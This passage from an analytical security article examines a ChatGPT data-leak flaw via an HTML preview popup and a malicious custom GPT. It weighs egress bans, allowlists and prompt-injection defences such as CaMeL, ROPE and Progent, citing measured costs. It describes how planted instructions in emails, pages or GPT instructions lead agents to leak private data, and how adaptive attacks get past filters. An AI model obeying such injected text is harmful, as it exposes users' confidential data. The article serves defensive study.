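A partial block still has some value because it stops attackers who know only the old routes and forces others to look for a less obvious one. For example, Lockdown Mode's published restrictions cover the route that ShadowLeak used, and the popup does not change that. The bypass is good evidence that a list of disabled features does not prove that data cannot leave, but it gives little reason to go back to relying on the model, which did worse in the experiment.

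### A list of features or a default ban

A list of restricted features, such as OpenAI's, is convenient for users, who can see what they are giving up and keep everything else. It is also fairly easy to build, because OpenAI can deal with the riskiest features first. But someone has to reconsider the list at every launch, and any feature that nobody considers stays on.

The alternative is to block all outbound traffic except for named exceptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends running an agent's tools with no outbound access by default and favors allowlists over blocklists. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) gives similar advice for the networks agents run on.

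A developer's oversight is also likely to be noticed sooner under a default ban than under a feature list. A feature the developer forgets won't work under the ban, and users will probably complain within days. Under a feature list, it will work as usual and may leak data for months.

A default ban has its own drawbacks. New features do not work until someone has reviewed them, and some may never be worth reviewing. Someone also has to maintain the exceptions while users and colleagues ask for more. If there are too few exceptions, the product becomes so frustrating that people turn the protection off, which personal users of Lockdown Mode can do in a moment.

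Every exception is also a possible way for private data to leave the system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits email, where a planted instruction can make the system send private data in a plausible message. Approved websites have a similar weakness, because an attacker may break into one of them or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere, as Tenable did with Bing's links. The exceptions therefore need finer rules, such as limits on who can receive the email.

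Asking the user to approve each request is a poor substitute for those rules. The user might approve a harmful request, and *Silent Egress* points out that constant approvals remove much of the benefit of automation.

Lockdown Mode already combines the two designs. Its browsing rule bans live requests, and administrators of managed workspaces choose which apps to permit. OpenAI could also keep each new feature off in Lockdown Mode until someone has tested it there. If it had done so in February, users in Lockdown Mode would have seen the code for a loan calculator but not the working calculator. That seems a small loss, although a determined user might have saved the code and opened it in her own browser, outside ChatGPT's sandbox.

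But a default ban alone would not have been enough. The HTML preview had something close to one, since it required approval before its scripts made outside requests, and the code-running environment in Check Point Research's March report had no direct internet access. In both cases, the ban missed a kind of traffic. With a default ban, the developer does not have to remember every feature, but the ban works only if the developer enforces it at a point that all traffic has to pass through.

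### What a ban on OpenAI's servers cannot reach

For browsing and Deep Research, that point is OpenAI's own network. But the popup's request went out from the user's device, so even a perfect ban enforced on OpenAI's servers would not have fixed the November flaw.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* also finds that network rules are effective where an agent makes requests from inside the provider's systems, but that they play a smaller role against flaws that act on the user's side, where the application has to provide most of the protection.

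OpenAI has several ways to do this, with different costs.

- It can have the browser forbid the action, as it did when it removed the popup permissions. This costs very little, but the developer has to know which permissions are dangerous.
- In a desktop app, it can go further, because it writes the whole program. It could refuse to open any window that the user did not request, or allow the preview to contact only OpenAI's servers.
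- It can run the page on its own servers and send the user only a picture of it. The outbound ban would then apply to the page, but a game or calculator would respond more slowly and cost more to run.
- It can show the code as text and not run it at all. This is the safest choice and also the least useful.

An employer can add its own restrictions, such as letting a computer reach only ChatGPT and a few other sites. That might suit a machine that staff use only for confidential work, but most employees need to visit unfamiliar websites every day.

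None of this fully prevents leaks through ordinary links, since the user may click one whose address contains private text. To stop that, the application would have to remove such links or make them unclickable, and the user would lose useful references too.

The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. Duggan points to flaws that another company found in the browsers built into five AI tools for software developers. He attributes both those flaws and the preview flaw to developers trusting embedded browsers more than they should.

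### Defences that assume the model will be fooled

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage at an earlier stage, by restricting what a model can do after it reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action that could do harm.

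The paper describes six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so instructions planted in them can't reach it. In a more flexible design, the model writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

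In the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the work and controls the tools but never reads untrusted content. A second model reads that content but has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says the design guarantees that no instruction hidden in untrusted content can make the planner call a tool. Such an instruction can only make the second model's answer wrong, but the plan may then use that answer.

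*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and records where each piece of data came from. Ordinary software can then refuse an action if the data involved came from the wrong place.

#### What the protection costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the drawbacks in ten case studies but don't measure them. In the safest design they consider for a programming assistant, the main model never receives outside code or documentation. It receives only a short, strictly formatted description of what the code can do, so the assistant loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, and they recommend building agents for specific tasks. That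 advice is hard for OpenAI to follow because ChatGPT is a very general-purpose product.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Its attack program rewrote the planted instructions after seeing whether earlier versions had worked. This exposed the weakness of filters that try to recognise malicious text. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the attacks succeeded once the program could adapt them.

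CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and attackers cannot get past it by rewording an attack if its rules are set correctly. But on four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. Another system, DRIFT, which compares the agent's actions with those it expects from the user's request, cut that share from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

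ROPE, a later defence, is designed to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill that her plumber emailed. ROPE first works out, from her request alone, that the account number may come from the plumber. Before the payment goes through, a fixed check requires that number to appear in an email that the mail system has verified as his. A number that appears only in someone else's email fails the check, however persuasive that email is.

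*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a value found only in text that an attacker could write can't reach a protected part of an action. In one set of tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the share of successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the assistant completed only 36.7% of its tasks, compared with 46.7% with no defence. Losing about a fifth of the completed tasks is a large loss for casual use, but perhaps acceptable to people who have already given up live browsing.

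Results from one test do not carry over reliably to another. Progent, which uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow, is the clearest example. In the *AutoDojo* tests, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. In the *ROPE* comparison, which used different tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of them with Progent in place.

*INFUSE* (2026) got more discouraging results when it tested versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted for agents that work by running commands on a computer. Neither measurably reduced the number of successful attacks, and Progent also lowered the share of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The only added defence that helped was a model trained to resist injections. The CaMeL version was simplified, and *INFUSE* does not extend its conclusion to the full system.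 But the result is a reason to keep improving the models as well as the software around them.

#### Would these defences have stopped the popup?

| Defence | What it guarantees | Measured cost | Would it have covered the popup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Planted text cannot choose which tools the agent uses | Largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models | Not by itself, because displaying a page is not a tool call |
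| ROPE | Protected values in an action come from an accepted source | 36.7% of tasks completed, against 46.7% without it | No, because it excludes harm outside tool calls |
| Progent | Tool calls stay within rules based on the user's request | From at most 7 percentage points to 40, depending on the test | Not by itself, for the same reason as CaMeL |
| Allow-list of websites | The agent's own requests go only to approved sites | Not measured in *Silent Egress* | Only if it also applied on the user's device |

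These defences mostly control tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. In the November flaw, the model only had to write a reply containing web code, so there would have been no tool call to check. Ma, Xiao and colleagues say that their defence does not cover attacks of this kind.

The general rule that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose also applies to what is displayed to the user. They write that an agent's output should not be able to leak sensitive information, and give embedded links as an example. A developer following this rule would treat displaying a working web page as an action with possible consequences, and would cut the page's network access whenever the model had read something untrusted. They also recommend limiting a model's output to a strict format where possible. A format that excluded web code would have prevented the attack.

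The malicious custom GPT also violates an assumption in much of this research, that the attacker's text arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email, and that the user and the developer's software are trustworthy. In Check Point's zero-click demonstration, the attacker had written the chatbot's own instructions, so a planner that trusted them would have followed the attacker from the start. Ignoring those instructions would have been safer, but it would have removed most of the GPT's customization.

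OpenAI's repair was much simpler than any of these systems and inconvenienced users very little. Defences by design could still reduce the number of attacks that reach the display, but they can't replace correct permissions there.

### What users and administrators can do

Duggan notes that neither OpenAI nor Check Point has published formal guidance for customers beyond the fix. Since this flaw has been fixed, the useful measures are those that address future flaws.

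On its help page, OpenAI leaves most of the work to administrators of managed workspaces. It ranks apps by risk and tells administrators to enable only the trusted apps and actions that members in Lockdown Mode need. A company's legal team, for example, might need to search contracts but not post comments on them from ChatGPT. An app can open only the files that the member is allowed to see in the connected service, so administrators can also limit a possible leak by removing access that members don't need. If an employee can open every folder in the company, a malicious instruction could be used to steal much more.

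Administrators can also configure many of the settings that Lockdown Mode does not change, which include memory and conversation sharing. Turning off memory, where possible, would keep details from old chats out of new ones. Turning off sharing would stop employees from publishing their own conversations, but probably not from opening a malicious one shared by an outsider.

Some Enterprise and Edu administrators can review records of what apps have done. These records could show a suspicious comment or message sent through a connected service, but they probably would not have shown the popup, because it did not use an app.

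Duggan's advice, which he presents as his own reading, is more cautious. He says an organisation that relies on Lockdown Mode should record it as a measure that reduces risk. He also says users should be careful with custom GPTs from unknown authors and suspicious of any window that asks them to update the app or sign in. He recommends keeping truly sensitive material out of a chat unless the user can account for every feature that displays content.

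Few people could pass that last test, since OpenAI's own list of restrictions omitted the HTML preview. A more practical precaution is to leave out the details that would do the most damage. The lawyer with the settlement letter could have asked for a draft with blanks for the sums, then filled in her client's figures herself. The GPT's author would have learned that someone was negotiating a settlement, but not the highest offer.

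According to TechRadar, Check Point advises companies to find out how their staff use AI, control which sensitive data staff expose to it, and consider the security of everything around the model, including connected services. A company can start without buying anything, by asking employees which tools they use and deciding which documents may go into them.

Check Point also sells products that closely match the advice. In August 2026, three months before it published the flaw, Check Point (2026) announced a firewall that lets security teams see and control how AI is used on their networks. Check Point says another of its products finds which AI tools employees use and checks their prompts for sensitive data.

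A check on prompts acts earlier than Lockdown Mode and can stop confidential text from reaching ChatGPT. It would have kept the lawyer's figures from leaking through the popup or any other route, but it would also have prevented her from using ChatGPT for the work she had turned on Lockdown Mode to do. The firewall is harder to judge, because no published test shows whether it would have distinguished the popup's request from an employee's visit to an unfamiliar website.
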